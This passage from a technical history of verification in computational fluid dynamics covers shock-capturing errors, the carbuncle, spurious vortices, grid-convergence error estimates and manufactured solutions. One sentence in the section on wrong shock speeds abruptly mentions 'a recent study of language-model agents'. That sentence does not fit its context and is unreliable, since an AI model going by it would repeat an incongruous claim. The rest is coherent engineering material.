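Suppose u is 2 behind a shock and 0 ahead of it. Each second, 2²/2 = 2 units of u enter the region from the left and none leave on the right. A shock moving right at speed s adds 2s units to the total each second, so s must be 1.

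An upwind program based on the first version computes

u_new(j) = u(j) − (Δt/Δx) u(j) [u(j) − u(j−1)]

In the first cell ahead of the shock, u(j) is 0, so its value doesn't change. In the cells behind the shock, both values are 2, so the bracket is zero and those cells don't change either. The shock therefore never moves. The computation shows no sign of instability, and a program checking for a steady solution would find a residual of exactly zero. A grid a thousand times finer gives the same stationary shock.

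The conservation form gives

u_new(j) = u(j) − (Δt/Δx) [u(j)²/2 − u(j−1)²/2]

Now the cell ahead gains 2Δt/Δx in the first step, and the shock starts to move. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the total grows by exactly 2 each second and the shock travels at the right average speed.

The program must also conserve the right quantity. Multiplying the Burgers equation by u gives (u²/2)_t + (u³/3)_x = 0, another conservation form with the same smooth solutions. This form conserves u²/2 instead of u, and the same calculation gives a shock speed of (8/3)/2, or 4/3, which is a third too fast. For a gas, the quantities to conserve are mass, momentum and total energy. A program that conserved entropy instead of energy could be right in smooth flow but would fail at shocks, because real shocks create entropy.

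In 1960 Lax and Wendroff proved the theorem that programs for computing shocks rely on. If the results of a consistent method in conservation form approach a definite flow as the cells and time steps shrink, that flow satisfies the conservation laws, even across jumps, so its shocks have the right speed. The theorem does not guarantee that the results approach any flow, and like the Lax equivalence theorem it does not give the error on a particular grid. More than one flow can also satisfy the conservation laws.

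A wrong shock speed is almost impossible to see in a picture, because a sharp shock looks just as good in the wrong position. The engineer can detect the error by adding up the conserved quantity over a region. In the example, 2 units enter each second but the total stays fixed, so 2 units are disappearing each second. This check is also useful where there are no shocks, because in a recent study of language-model agents, non-conservative transport produced changes that looked like chemistry.

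### Expansion shocks

Suppose next that u is −1 to the left of a point and +1 to the right. The two sides move apart, and the correct solution is a smooth ramp between them that widens with time. A stationary jump would also conserve u, since u²/2 is 1/2 on both sides. Gas flows have the same ambiguity, and a false jump of this kind is called an expansion shock.

Some of the most respected methods for gas flow can produce a physically false jump. They build on an idea of the Soviet mathematician Sergei Godunov, who treated the gas in each cell as uniform and asked what would happen at the boundary between two neighbouring cells if nothing held them apart. This is the Riemann problem, and a formula that solves it is a Riemann solver. Philip Roe devised an approximate solver that needs much less computation and became very popular. Roe's formula sets the amount of smoothing according to the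 speed of the jump. The jump from −1 to +1 has zero speed, so the formula applies no smoothing. Exactly half a unit per second crosses every face, so nothing changes and the jump survives on every grid.

Quirk's *A Contribution to the Great Riemann Solver Debate* (1992; journal publication 1994) collected failures of this sort. In one test, a shock moving at 5.09 times the speed of sound passes a right-angled corner. The gas should expand smoothly behind the corner, but Godunov's own method computed an expansion that was nearly a jump. The basic form of Roe's solver failed more obviously, computing a physically impossible negative pressure near the corner.

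An expansion shock breaks the second law of thermodynamics, so engineers can test for one directly in a single finished run. For air at moderate temperatures, the quantity p/ρ^1.4, where p is pressure and ρ is density, rises whenever entropy rises. In scaled units, one of the genuine shocks in Quirk's study takes the gas from a density and pressure of 1 to a density of 3.86 and a pressure of 10.33, which raises the quantity from 1 to about 1.56. If gas passed through the same jump in the other direction, the quantity would fall from 1.56 to 1, which is impossible without cooling. Researchers have published several corrections to Roe's solver, but Quirk points out that some need retuning for each new problem and that it may be unclear how several corrections interact.

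### The carbuncle

When air meets a blunt nose at high speed, a curved shock forms in front of the nose. Roe's solver sometimes computes this shock with a lump growing forward from its centre, which researchers call the carbuncle. Quirk shows one at ten times the speed of sound. The carbuncle is more likely at high speeds and when the rows of cells line up with the shock, but engineers like to line them up this way to compute the shock sharply.

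A large carbuncle looks odd to anyone who knows what the shock should look like, but the shape isn't absurd in itself, because a real spike on the nose would push the shock forward in a similar way. Quirk also found a related fault in which a shock reflected from a ramp has an unexplained kink. Other researchers had published similarly strange results, and he complained that suspect results often appeared in the literature with little or no criticism. Oberkampf and Blottner (1997), in *Issues in Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification and Validation*, suggest why such results might persist. A misleading simulation in a conference paper or journal article usually has no practical consequences, whereas one used to design an oil platform or a reactor vessel can have very serious ones.

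To study the mechanism, Quirk simulated a flat shock moving down a straight channel at six times the speed of sound. The grid was 20 cells wide and 800 long, and he shifted the points along its centre line alternately up and down by a millionth of a cell. Nothing visible happened until the shock had travelled 15 channel widths. Then the density and pressure began to alternate from cell to cell along the shock, the alternation grew, and the shock fell apart. The program kept running without crashing, but the flow it computed was wrong.

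He explained much of this with a small calculation. Suppose the pressure alternates by ±p from one cell to the next along the shock, and the density by ±r. With Roe's solver, one time step changes them to

p_new = (1 − 2C) p

r_new = r − (2C/a²) p

where a is the speed of sound and C is the Courant number based on it. The pressure ripple dies away if C is less than 1, but at each step it feeds the density ripple. By the time a single disturbance p has vanished from the pressure, it has left a permanent change of −p/a² in the density. If the shock supplies small disturbances of the same sign over and over, their effects add up without limit. Quirk suspected that strong shocks do this but could not prove it.

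He made the same calculation for HLLE, a simpler solver by Bernd Einfeldt. Both ripples then shrink by the factor 1 − 2C, and neither affects the other. Quirk advised using HLLE close to strong shocks and a sharper solver elsewhere. This removed the carbuncle and the kink without blurring the rest of the flow. He thought every solver then available, including HLLE, would fail in some circumstances.

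A finer grid doesn't help here and can make the problem worse. Quirk noticed the alternating pattern only in very detailed simulations. *Shock wave instability and the carbuncle phenomenon* points out that Lax and Wendroff's theorem doesn't rule out a carbuncle on any finite grid, and that successively finer grids should eventually produce the instability. Repeating the computation on the same grid with a different solver is more useful. The same study does this for a cylinder at ten times the speed of sound, comparing Roe's solver with HLLE on a grid of 80 by 160 cells.

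Repeating a computation with a different program may not expose a false result. Quirk at first blamed a programming mistake and searched his code exhaustively without finding one. He then asked a colleague to try the problem with an independently written code, and the same fault appeared. This agreement was good evidence that neither code had a bug, but it was no evidence that the flow was real.

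The carbuncle may be partly a real instability in the equations, set off by numerical noise. Einfeldt (2010), in *On the plane-wave Riemann Problem in Fluid Dynamics*, analysed the boundary between two bodies of gas that move together but have different densities. He reports a proof that this boundary is unstable to small disturbances in two dimensions when the gas has no friction, and argues that numerical noise behind a shock can trigger the instability.

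### Vortices that vanish on a finer grid

False triggers can also produce flows with nothing odd about them. The standard example starts with a band of fluid moving to the right between fluid moving to the left, in a square box whose opposite edges join up. With the side of the box as the unit of length, the starting speed in the lower half is

u = tanh[(y − ¼)/δ]

and the upper half is its mirror image. The speed changes from −1 to +1 across two thin layers, each roughly δ thick. A slight up-and-down motion in the shape of a single sine wave disturbs them. Layers like these are naturally unstable, so the disturbance grows, and each layer rolls up into one large vortex. The correct solution has two vortices joined by thin, stretched strips of spinning fluid.

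Brown and Minion (1995), in *Performance of under-resolved two-dimensional incompressible flow simulations*, computed this kind of flow on grids of different fineness, using a Godunov method adapted to fluids of constant density. When the cells were small enough, the Godunov method did as well as an accurate centred method. On coarser grids, the centred method gave solutions full of ripples one cell wide, much as Gresho and Lee would have expected. The Godunov method sometimes gave smooth flows that looked physical but had extra vortices that disappeared on finer grids.

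A grid can easily be too coarse for such a flow. If δ were a hundredth of the width of the box (an invented figure), a grid of 64 by 64 cells would have cells wider than δ. A grid of 512 by 512 would put about five cells across δ, but the large vortices would then stretch the strips between them even thinner.

Minion and Brown (1997), in *Performance of under-resolved two-dimensional incompressible flow simulations, II*, found the same false vortices with every type of method they tried when the grid was coarse enough. They tested six methods: Godunov's, two centred methods, an upwind method, one that estimates slopes from the smoothest nearby cells, and one that represents the flow mostly by waves. The small error in each method's formulas disturbs a thin strip, which rolls up just as a real one would if something disturbed it. Only the initial disturbance is false, and the vortex then grows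 realistically. This makes the result very hard to recognise as false, because an expert would look for exactly this behaviour in an unstable layer.

Drikakis, Margolin and Smolarkiewicz, in *On “Spurious” Eddies*, ran hundreds of simulations to find out which features of a method cause the extra vortex. They found no simple rule. More accurate interpolation didn't reliably prevent it, and either more or less dissipation could remove it, depending on how the method applied the change. They did find one likely source. A program often computes the velocity that carries momentum slightly differently from the velocity that makes up the momentum. In the equation for the spin of the fluid, this leaves terms such as

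ũ_x u_y − u_x ũ_y

where ũ is the carrying velocity. If ũ and u were equal, the terms would cancel exactly. When they differ a little, the program creates spin from nothing. Changing how the program averaged the carrying velocity was enough to remove the extra vortex in some cases.

Drikakis and colleagues tabulate results for 13 variants of the methods on a coarse and a fine grid. Four variants produced the extra vortex on the coarse grid, and only one of them, which used some first-order upwinding, still produced it on the fine grid. They write that all their methods converge to the correct solution as the grid becomes finer, and this variant may well do so on still finer grids. But an engineer who had run it on just those two grids would have seen the false vortex both times and taken the agreement as confirmation that it was real.

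They also question whether the two-vortex solution should be called correct, because it depends on a perfectly smooth starting disturbance, which no real flow has. When they started from random noise instead, every method produced the additional vortex, and they suggest that the three-vortex flow is more physical. This is a fair point about validation, but the original result still fails verification, because the program was given a smooth start and didn't compute the flow that follows from it. The truncation error also need not match the noise in any particular real flow, so the false vortex could easily have the wrong strength or position.

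They also warn against judging a method by this one feature. Some methods that produced the extra vortex tracked the loss of energy in finely resolved simulations better than methods that avoided it. Less artificial diffusion isn't always safer either. Kirby and Karniadakis, in *Under-Resolution and Diagnostics in Spectral Simulations of Complex-Geometry Flows*, note that spectral methods, which represent the flow by smooth functions such as waves, add so little artificial diffusion that they may exaggerate both the size and the frequency of fluctuations on a coarse grid.

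### Choosing the second computation

The eye catches impossible values and patterns one cell wide, provided that the plotting software hasn't smoothed them away. It is poor at catching a false effect that resembles something real fluids do. A second computation can expose many of these effects, but the engineer has to choose it with a particular error in mind:

| False effect | Easy to see? | What a finer grid does | Another useful test |
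|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial diffusion | Rarely | Reduces it slowly | Use a less diffusive formula |
| Wiggles | Usually | Reduces or removes them | Look for impossible values |
| Checkerboard pressure | Only in unsmoothed values | May leave it | Plot the stored cell values |
| Wrong shock speed | No | May leave it | Balance the conserved quantities |
| Expansion shock | Sometimes | May leave it | Look for falling entropy |
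| Carbuncle | When large | Can make it worse | Change the Riemann solver |
| False vortices | No | Usually removes them | Change the method |

For everyday flows without shocks, changing the grid is the natural first choice. An engineer without the computing power for a finer grid can run a coarser one, since doubling the width of the cells in all three directions cuts the computation to about a sixteenth. If a vortex appears on only one of the two grids, it needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

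Chaotic flows complicate the comparison. *On reference solutions and the sensitivity of the 2D Kelvin–Helmholtz instability problem* (2018) considers a layer that starts with random noise and breaks into many small vortices, which merge until one remains. A tiny change in such a flow can alter when and where two vortices merge, so even two good simulations may show a vortex in different places at the same moment. Engineers can still compare averages, or the early part of the run before small differences grow.

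## Measuring numerical error, 1986 to 2010

Repeating a simulation on a finer grid shows whether the answer changes, but engineers also need to know how far the new answer is from the exact solution of the equations. Richardson published a way to estimate that distance in 1910, in a paper on the stresses in a masonry dam. CFD researchers could ignore his method until journals began to require some evidence of accuracy.

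### What the journals demanded

In March 1986, *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* (Roache, Ghia and White, 1986) announced that ASME's Journal of Fluids Engineering would reject papers on computed flows whose authors had not systematically tested the numerical error and estimated the accuracy of their results.

The 1993 revision, the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*, had ten points and was much more specific. Authors had to describe their numerical method exactly, and citing a general textbook was not enough. The method had to be at least second-order accurate in space, which means halving the cell width cuts the error to about a quarter once the cells are small enough. With a first-order method the error only halves, and the editors called the effect of its artificial diffusion "devastating".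 Authors also had to show results on several clearly different grids, estimate the error left by stopping the iterations, demonstrate that their time steps were short enough and explain their boundary conditions.

The journal also refused to treat success on a standard test problem as evidence about a different class of problem, or "reasonable agreement" with an experiment as justification for a calculation on a single grid. The editors accepted that many engineers would go on using first-order methods on one grid for practical work, but they did not want to archive the results. They thought cheap workstations had become fast enough to make its demands fair. Shyy and Sindir (1994) responded in the same journal with the two-page *Comments on Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*.

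The AIAA journals adopted a shorter rule, the *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy*, in January 1994. They refuse numerical solutions that fail to address accuracy adequately, and also measurements reported without a statement of their accuracy. Later guidance asks authors to address the errors from the grid, the time step and the iterations separately, and to cite earlier tests of the code. It recommends second-order methods for smooth flows but allows first-order methods for flows with shocks.

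That exception is sensible, because formally second-order methods are usually only first-order accurate when the flow contains a shock. The order also describes how fast the error falls as the grid is refined, not how large it is on a particular grid. A first-order method with an error of 1 per cent on the engineer's grid is better than a second-order method with an error of 3 per cent there, even if the second-order method would be more accurate on a much finer grid. Still, the rule excluded some very bad calculations. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, repeats a joke that first-order upwinding always produces an answer, but produces the same one at every Reynolds number. The rule was also easy for reviewers to enforce.

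In 2008 the Journal of Fluids Engineering added a five-step procedure for estimating the error caused by the grid. Authors run the simulation on three or more systematically refined grids, then report the rate at which the answer converges and an error band. The journal promises not to challenge this method. Authors may use another, but reviewers will then judge whether it is adequate, so an author who mainly wants to publish an application has a strong reason to use the recommended one.

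### Estimating the error from three grids

Suppose an engineer computes the drag of a wing on three grids, each with cells half as wide as those of the grid before, and gets 320, 296 and 290 counts. Aircraft engineers measure drag in counts, and one count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient.

When the cells are small enough, the error in such a number is nearly proportional to a power of the cell width h:

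f(h) = F + C h^p

Here f(h) is the computed drag, F is the drag that an infinitely fine grid would give, C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. The full error also contains higher powers of h, but these shrink faster and become negligible on fine enough grids. Engineers say such grids are in the asymptotic range.

Let f1, f2 and f3 be the drags on the fine, medium and coarse grids, let h be the cell width on the fine grid, and let r be the factor by which the cell width grows from each grid to the next coarser one. Subtracting the formula for one grid from the formula for another removes F:

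f2 − f1 = C h^p (r^p − 1)

f3 − f2 = C h^p r^p (r^p − 1)

Dividing the lower line by the upper one removes C as well, so that

r^p = (f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1)

p = ln[(f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1)] / ln r

For the wing, the changes are 24 and 6 counts. Their ratio is 4 and r is 2, so p, the observed order of accuracy, is 2. If the method is also second-order in theory, the match is a good sign that the grids are in the asymptotic range.

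The error on the fine grid is C h^p, and the equation for f2 − f1 now gives it directly:

error = (f2 − f1) / (r^p − 1) = 6 / 3 = 2 counts

Subtracting this error from 290 gives an estimate of 288 counts for F. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation. Engineers often still report 290. Roache points out that if the engineer extrapolates the velocity and pressure at every point, the new values no longer satisfy the grid equations and may not conserve mass. He therefore uses the extrapolation only to estimate the error.

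The grids needn't differ by a factor of two. The Journal of Fluids Engineering gives an example in which turbulent flow separates at a downward step and rejoins the floor further along. Grids of 4,500, 8,000 and 18,000 cells put that point at 5.863, 5.972 and 6.063 in scaled units. Because the grids are two-dimensional, the cell width shrinks by the square root of the increase in cell count, which gives factors of 1.33 and 1.5. These factors differ, so the engineer has to find p by trial and correction. The result is a p of 1.53 and an extrapolated distance of 6.17.

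### From an estimate to an error band

Richardson extrapolation gives a best guess at the error, and the real error may well be larger. Roache presented a way of turning the guess into an error band in 1993 and published it in the Journal of Fluids Engineering the following year. He multiplies the guess by a safety factor F_s and calls the result the grid convergence index, or GCI:

GCI = F_s × |f2 − f1| / (r^p − 1)

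Roache recommends a factor of 1.25 when an engineer has run three or more careful grids and measured p from them. The band for the wing is then ±2.5 counts (1.25 × 2), or 0.86 per cent of 290.

An engineer with only two grids cannot measure p and has to assume the textbook value. Roache recommends a factor of 3 in that case. He remarks that engineers often do two-grid studies reluctantly, because an editor insisted. From the medium and fine grids alone, the band for the wing would be 3 × 6/3, or 6 counts, the same as the change between the two grids. The larger factor also protects against the common mistake of treating a method as second-order when it is really first-order. The error on the fine grid is then 6/(2 − 1), or 6 counts, which the band just covers. A factor of 1.25 would have given a band of only 2.5 counts.

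The value 1.25 came from experience. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, explains that researchers examined several hundred CFD cases and found that a factor of 1.25 made the band wide enough in about 95 per cent of them. Engineers therefore treat the GCI as a 95 per cent band, but because this figure is a success rate on past cases, an engineer with an unusually difficult flow has less reason to rely on it.

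Freitas helped to write the ASME standard on verification and validation, released in December 2009, which uses the same procedure. He also checks it against a finer grid. In his simulation, a TNT charge explodes in a rigid box full of fluid, and grids with 4, 8, 16 and 20 cells across the charge give a range for the later pressure at three places. He then compares the ranges with the pressures from a grid with 32 cells across the charge:

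| Place | Predicted range (megapascals) | Pressure on the finest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the box | 15.18 to 15.50 | 15.47 |
| Side of the box | 15.02 to 15.44 | 15.40 |
| In the fluid | 14.76 to 15.72 | 15.39 |

All three pressures fall inside their ranges, and Freitas concludes that the approach is valid and the safety factor about right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranges should contain the exact solution, and the pressures on the finest grid are still approximate. The pressures at the corner and the side are close to the top of their ranges, and both would fall outside if they rose by another 0.05 megapascals on still finer grids.

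### Why a small change is not a small error

Engineers often write something like "doubling the grid changed the answer by 6 per cent" and leave readers to assume that the remaining error is at most 6 per cent. Whether it is depends on the order of accuracy and on what "doubling" meant. Some engineers halve the width of the cells. Others double the number of cells, which in three dimensions makes each cell only about a fifth narrower, so that r is 1.26. Dividing 6 per cent by r^p − 1 gives the estimated error on the finer grid:

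| What the engineer did | Order 2 | Order 1 | Order ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved the cell width | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| Doubled the number of cells | 10% | 23% | 49% |

The same sentence can therefore describe an error of 2 per cent or of nearly 50 per cent. An engineer could make a poor result look settled by refining the grid very slightly and reporting the tiny change. The Journal of Fluids Engineering asks for cell widths that differ by a factor of more than 1.3, though it says this number comes from experience rather than a derivation.

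Each quantity of interest also needs its own error estimate, and it makes little sense to call a whole calculation "converged". Roache notes that even lift and drag converge at different rates, so an engineer cannot use the error in one as an estimate of the error in the other.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula works only if a single power of h dominates the error. If all the grids are too coarse, their results can miss the same feature and still agree. Drikakis and colleagues, for example, found the same false vortex on two grids. Roache cites a simulation of jets blowing into a crosswind in which even 2.4 million grid points were too few to settle the velocity and turbulence.

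An engineer who can run a fourth grid can use it to test the formula. If the drag of the wing converges at order 2, the fourth grid should change it by a quarter of 6 counts, to 288.5. A result of 285 would mean that the earlier match with the textbook order was luck. Freitas says that showing p is constant takes at least four grids, and perhaps five or six when the results are noisy. The standard requires only three, to keep the work manageable.

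The formula can magnify small errors in its inputs. Suppose the engineer stops the iterations on the finest grid a little early, and the program prints 289 counts instead of 290. The observed order falls from 2 to 1.8, and the extrapolated drag falls from 288 to 286.1. If the program prints 291, the order rises to 2.3 and the extrapolated drag to 289.7. In both cases, an iterative error of 1 count moves the estimate by almost 2. The Journal of Fluids Engineering asks for an iterative error at least ten times smaller than the discretisation error, but Freitas, citing work by Luís Eça and Martin Hoekstra, thinks it should be a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

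Sometimes the computed value moves back and forth as the grid becomes finer. In one example from the Journal of Fluids Engineering, the velocity at a point behind the step is 6.09 on the coarse grid, 5.96 on the medium grid and 6.00 on the fine one. The journal's procedure ignores the change of direction and gives a band of 0.5 per cent, or about 0.03, which is smaller than the last change of 0.04. The band is reasonable only if the swings keep shrinking at the same rate, and three values are too few to establish that.

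Such behaviour is common at individual points in a flow. At 22 points along a line behind the step, the observed order ranged from 0.012 to 8.47. When the cell width halves, the lowest order gives an estimated error 120 times the change between grids, and the highest gives one about 1/350 of that change. Neither estimate is credible, so the journal's remedy is to use the average order, here 1.49, at every point. Turbulence is not the only cause. In a smooth, slow flow over a similar step, the answer moved back and forth from grid to grid at 80 per cent of the points.

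Even when the error follows a simple formula, the answer can change direction as the grid is refined. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, credits Christopher Roy with showing that this happens when a program mixes first-order and second-order formulas. Suppose the exact drag is 288 and the error in counts is −6h + 2h², where h is the cell width measured in units of the finest grid's cell width. (These figures are invented too.) Three grids with h equal to 4, 2 and 1 then give 296, 284 and 284. The last two answers are both 4 counts too low, although most engineers would be pleased to see no change between them. Halving h again would give 285.5. The formula for p would require dividing by zero. The Journal of Fluids Engineering recommends running more grids when the change is very close to zero, because this may be a sign of back-and-forth convergence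 and only rarely means that the program has reached the exact answer.

An engineer who relies on the textbook order p can underestimate the error when the flow contains a shock. If p is really 1 and the engineer assumes 2, the error estimated by halving the cell size is only a third of the true one. Measuring p from three grids usually exposes the mistake, although the measured value can fall between 1 and 2 if the shock causes only part of the error.

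Large-eddy simulation poses a deeper difficulty because the cell width usually determines which eddies the program computes and which it leaves to the turbulence model. On a finer grid, the program therefore computes more eddies and models fewer. Freitas warns that the engineer may end up solving a different problem on each grid, with no single F for the results to approach. One remedy is to fix the size that separates computed from modelled eddies while refining the grid, but this requires many more cells to compute the same eddies.

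A similar problem arises in RANS when a program uses a special rule for the cells along a wall. The rule assumes that the cell nearest the wall reaches beyond the thinnest layer of slow fluid, so shrinking that cell too far breaks the assumption. Roache suggests treating the rule as part of the boundary condition and refining only the grid outside that layer.

### Fitting a curve through more grids

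Eça and Hoekstra deal with noisy results by computing the flow on at least four grids, more than the formula needs. They then fit the curve F + C h^p to all the results by least squares, choosing the values of F, C and p that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the results.

In an invented example, four grids with squared cell widths in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and 4 give drags of 291, 292, 296 and 297 counts. An engineer who used only the results 291, 292 and 297 would find an observed order of 4.6 and an error band of 0.3 counts. Another who used only 291, 296 and 297 would find a negative order, as if refinement made the error grow. A scatter of about one count in the drags is enough to produce this disagreement.

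Fitting all four results, with the order held at 2 to keep the arithmetic short, gives

f = 288.5 + 2.2 h²

Every result is within 0.9 counts of this curve. The estimated error on the finest grid is 291 − 288.5, or 2.5 counts, about eight times the first engineer's band. Eça and Hoekstra also widen the band to allow for scatter. The scatter here is about 1 count, so a sensible allowance would be 1.25 × 2.5 + 1, or roughly 4 counts.

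The Journal of Fluids Engineering suggests considering the least-squares version when convergence is noisy, which it says is not unusual. A fitted curve can't make up for grids that are all too coarse, and running four or more grids may take more computing time than the engineer has.

Freitas saves computing time by studying one typical case thoroughly and using the grid it justifies for similar runs. His example is flow through the gap between a tube and an inner rod with a wire wrapped around it. He ran five grids, from 0.4 million cells to 10 million, and chose the one with eight cells across the wire. Its error band for the total friction was 2 per cent, which was more than good enough, and it took 30 per cent as long to run as the next finer grid and 20 per cent as long as the finest. He advises repeating the study if later cases become very different from the typical one, though engineers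 have to judge when that has happened.

### Testing a program with an invented solution

A grid study can look perfect even when the program contains a mistake. If a programmer gives a friction term the wrong sign, the program may converge at exactly the expected order to the solution of the wrong equations. Roache therefore treats testing a program and testing a calculation as separate jobs. An engineer has to do both, because a program that has passed every test can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid.

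Testing a program well requires a problem with a known exact solution, and the Navier–Stokes equations have few such solutions. In 1984 Roache and Stanly Steinberg published a way around this, now known as the method of manufactured solutions. The engineer chooses a solution, calculates the source term that makes it satisfy the equations, and adds that term to the program. The engineer then runs the program on several grids and compares the results with the chosen solution.

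A layer of fluid on a fixed floor makes a simple example. Let its depth and viscosity both be 1, and let the velocity u depend only on the height y. In steady flow, friction balances the driving force Q:

u_yy + Q = 0

where u_yy is the curvature of the velocity profile. The engineer chooses u = y³, simply because it is easy to differentiate. Its curvature is 6y, so Q has to be −6y. The velocity is 0 at the floor, and its slope at the top is 3. No ordinary fluid would experience such a force, but the test concerns only mathematics, so this doesn't matter.

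Inside the layer the program estimates the curvature from three neighbouring points, and for y³ that estimate happens to be exact. All the error therefore comes from the top boundary, where the program has to impose the slope. A second-order formula does this with the last three grid points:

[3u(N) − 4u(N−1) + u(N−2)] / (2h) = 3

The program then computes the velocity as y³ + 2h²y. Now suppose the programmer used only the last two points by mistake:

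[u(N) − u(N−1)] / h = 3

The computed velocity becomes y³ + (3h − h²)y. At the top of the layer, where the exact velocity is 1, the errors are as follows:

| Cells | Correct program | Program with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02000 | 0.290 |
| 20 | 0.00500 | 0.148 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 0.074 |
| Observed order | 2.0 | about 1.0 |

One wrong formula at one boundary point has made the entire solution first-order. The program still produces a smooth curve, and its answer still approaches the right one on finer grids, so an engineer who only checked that the error was falling would miss the mistake. If the programmer had instead entered a viscosity 1 per cent too high, the error at the top would level off near 0.02, however fine the grid.

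Roache reports real mistakes of this size. In a commercial program for groundwater flow, a first-order error in a single corner cell lowered the observed order of the whole solution to one. In another groundwater program, the cause was how the program treated the thickness of the water-bearing layer along one boundary. He says that analysts new to the method tend to doubt that it is sensitive enough, but those who stay unhappy with it usually complain that it is too sensitive.

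The method extends to much harder equations because the engineer only has to differentiate the chosen solution and never has to solve anything by hand. Roache uses the Burgers equation with a viscosity α:

u_t + u u_x = α u_xx

He chooses u = A + sin B, where B stands for x − Ct and A and C are constants. Putting this into the equation and moving everything to one side gives the source:

Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B

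To test a program for a different equation, the engineer can keep the same chosen solution and change only Q. For the full Navier–Stokes equations, Q can fill pages, but algebra software can derive it and write it as code, so the engineer doesn't have to read it.

Roache and Steinberg developed the method to check code written by a machine. The algebra program Macsyma had produced about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, using what Roache in 1998 called artificial intelligence methods. He thought nobody could check the code by reading it, but the grid tests convinced him it was correct. In his view, reading the source is neither necessary nor sufficient for verification, which should treat the program as a closed box.

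### Mistakes the method finds and misses

In 2000 Salari and Knupp, at Sandia National Laboratories, tried the method on programs with planted mistakes. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes these as blind tests, in which the tester does not know beforehand what is wrong. Salari and Knupp concluded that the method can identify any coding mistake that changes the order of accuracy but misses some other kinds.

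The positive half of that conclusion is almost true by definition, since a test that measures the order will detect a change in it. The evidence is useful because it shows that ordinary programming mistakes often do change the order, as Roache's groundwater cases also show. Salari and Knupp were highly confident that the procedure finds every mistake that prevents a program from solving its equations correctly. Their confidence is reasonable for the parts of the program that the test runs, but large programs have many options that users can combine in ways nobody has tested. Roache lists such combinations, and formulas that switch on only under certain conditions, among the harder sources of error.

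The chosen solution must also use every term in the equations. The layer of fluid described above would be a poor test of a complete flow program because the term for the fluid carrying its own momentum has no effect there. A programmer could get that term completely wrong and the program would still pass. Roache says that some early claims for the accuracy of commercial programs rested on simple textbook flows with this weakness. Freitas adds that unrealistic solutions are often better for testing than realistic ones, since some terms in a realistic flow may be so small that a mistake in them goes unnoticed.

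Some faults in a solver, such as one that doubles the number of iterations, don't change the answer, and Roache does not count them as failures of verification. Some approximations also don't improve with a finer grid. If an engineer ends the computed region too close behind a car, the artificial boundary will disturb the wake on every grid. To find out how much, the engineer has to move the boundary and run the simulation again.

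An engineer can also make the same mistake in the program and in the test. If a manual misprints a constant in a turbulence model and the engineer copies it into both the program and the derivation of Q, the program will pass the test with the wrong constant. Manufactured solutions cannot reveal model error either, such as a turbulence model that describes the real flow badly even with the right constant.

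The test can also fail a correct program, because stopping the iterations early can lower the observed order. Roache recommends tightening the stopping rule to see whether the order changes, and he warns that the default rules in commercial programs are often far too loose.

Despite these limits, the method is much stronger than the testing most users of commercial CFD could see in practice. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) admired the roughly 270 documented test cases supplied with Ansys and Abaqus, two leading programs best known for computing stresses in solids. They found nothing comparable in the commercial CFD programs they examined, though they had not surveyed every major one. They also cited a study in which three unnamed commercial CFD programs did badly on fairly simple test problems. This did not shock them, although it shocked some people.

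Even the documented cases could have been more demanding, because most aimed to show adequate engineering accuracy and did not measure the numerical error. One set of documentation argued that an exact comparison could need infinitely many cells and would be "neither practical nor desirable". Oberkampf and Trucano disagree completely, and the layer of fluid supports their view because three small grids were enough to tell a correct program from a faulty one.

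### Comparing two programs

Buyers of commercial programs often can't add a source term to the code, but they can compare its results with those of another program that solves the same equations. Many engineers run each program on one grid and are satisfied when the numbers are close. Comparing the programs over several grids is much more informative.

Suppose that programs A, B and C compute the drag of the same wing, with the cells half as wide on each successive grid:

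| Grid | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 320 | 300 | 310 |
| Medium | 296 | 291 | 298 |
| Fine | 290 | 288.75 | 295 |
| Extrapolated | 288 | 288 | 294 |

On the medium grid, A and C differ by 2 counts and A and B by 5, so an engineer with only that grid would suspect B. The extrapolated results suggest instead that A and B are solving the same equations with different numerical errors, and that C is probably solving slightly different ones. All three converge at order 2, so none would look suspicious on its own.

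A difference like C's can easily come from the turbulence model. The common models exist in several versions, and programmers sometimes change a term or a constant without renaming the model. NASA's Turbulence Modeling Resource, a public website, lists the equations of each version under a separate name. It also provides simple flows, such as air passing over a flat plate, with series of grids and results from NASA's own programs CFL3D and FUN3D. Someone who has just added a turbulence model to a new program can run it on the same grids and see whether the drag approaches the same value.

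Agreement there is good evidence that the newcomer has programmed the model as written, at least for flows of that kind. It is weaker evidence than agreement with a manufactured solution, because nobody knows the exact answer and the reference programs have numerical errors. Programs can also agree because their authors copied the same formula or chose the same flawed method, as Quirk found when a colleague's independently written code reproduced his broken shock.

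## Comparing simulation with experiment, 1968 to 2009

An engineer who has estimated the numerical error still needs an experiment to test the equations, and a way to decide how much of any disagreement between simulation and experiment comes from the model. Engineers had plenty of experiments by the 1960s, but no standard method for estimating the model's share of the disagreement until 2009.

### The Stanford conferences

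In August 1968, 75 invited participants spent six days at Stanford University discussing how to predict turbulent boundary layers, the thin layers of slowed, eddying fluid next to a surface (Kline, Moffatt and Morkovin, 1969, *Report on the AFOSR-IFP-Stanford conference on computation of turbulent boundary layers*). Some methods calculated only overall properties, such as the layer's thickness, while newer ones solved partial differential equations for the velocity at every height above the surface. Reynolds (1975), in *Computation of Turbulent Flows*, writes that the newer methods were more accurate and general, and that the conference mainly served to make them respectable.

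Researchers then produced elaborate turbulence models faster than anyone could test them. Reynolds noted that by 1975 programs were computing quantities that were difficult or impossible to measure.

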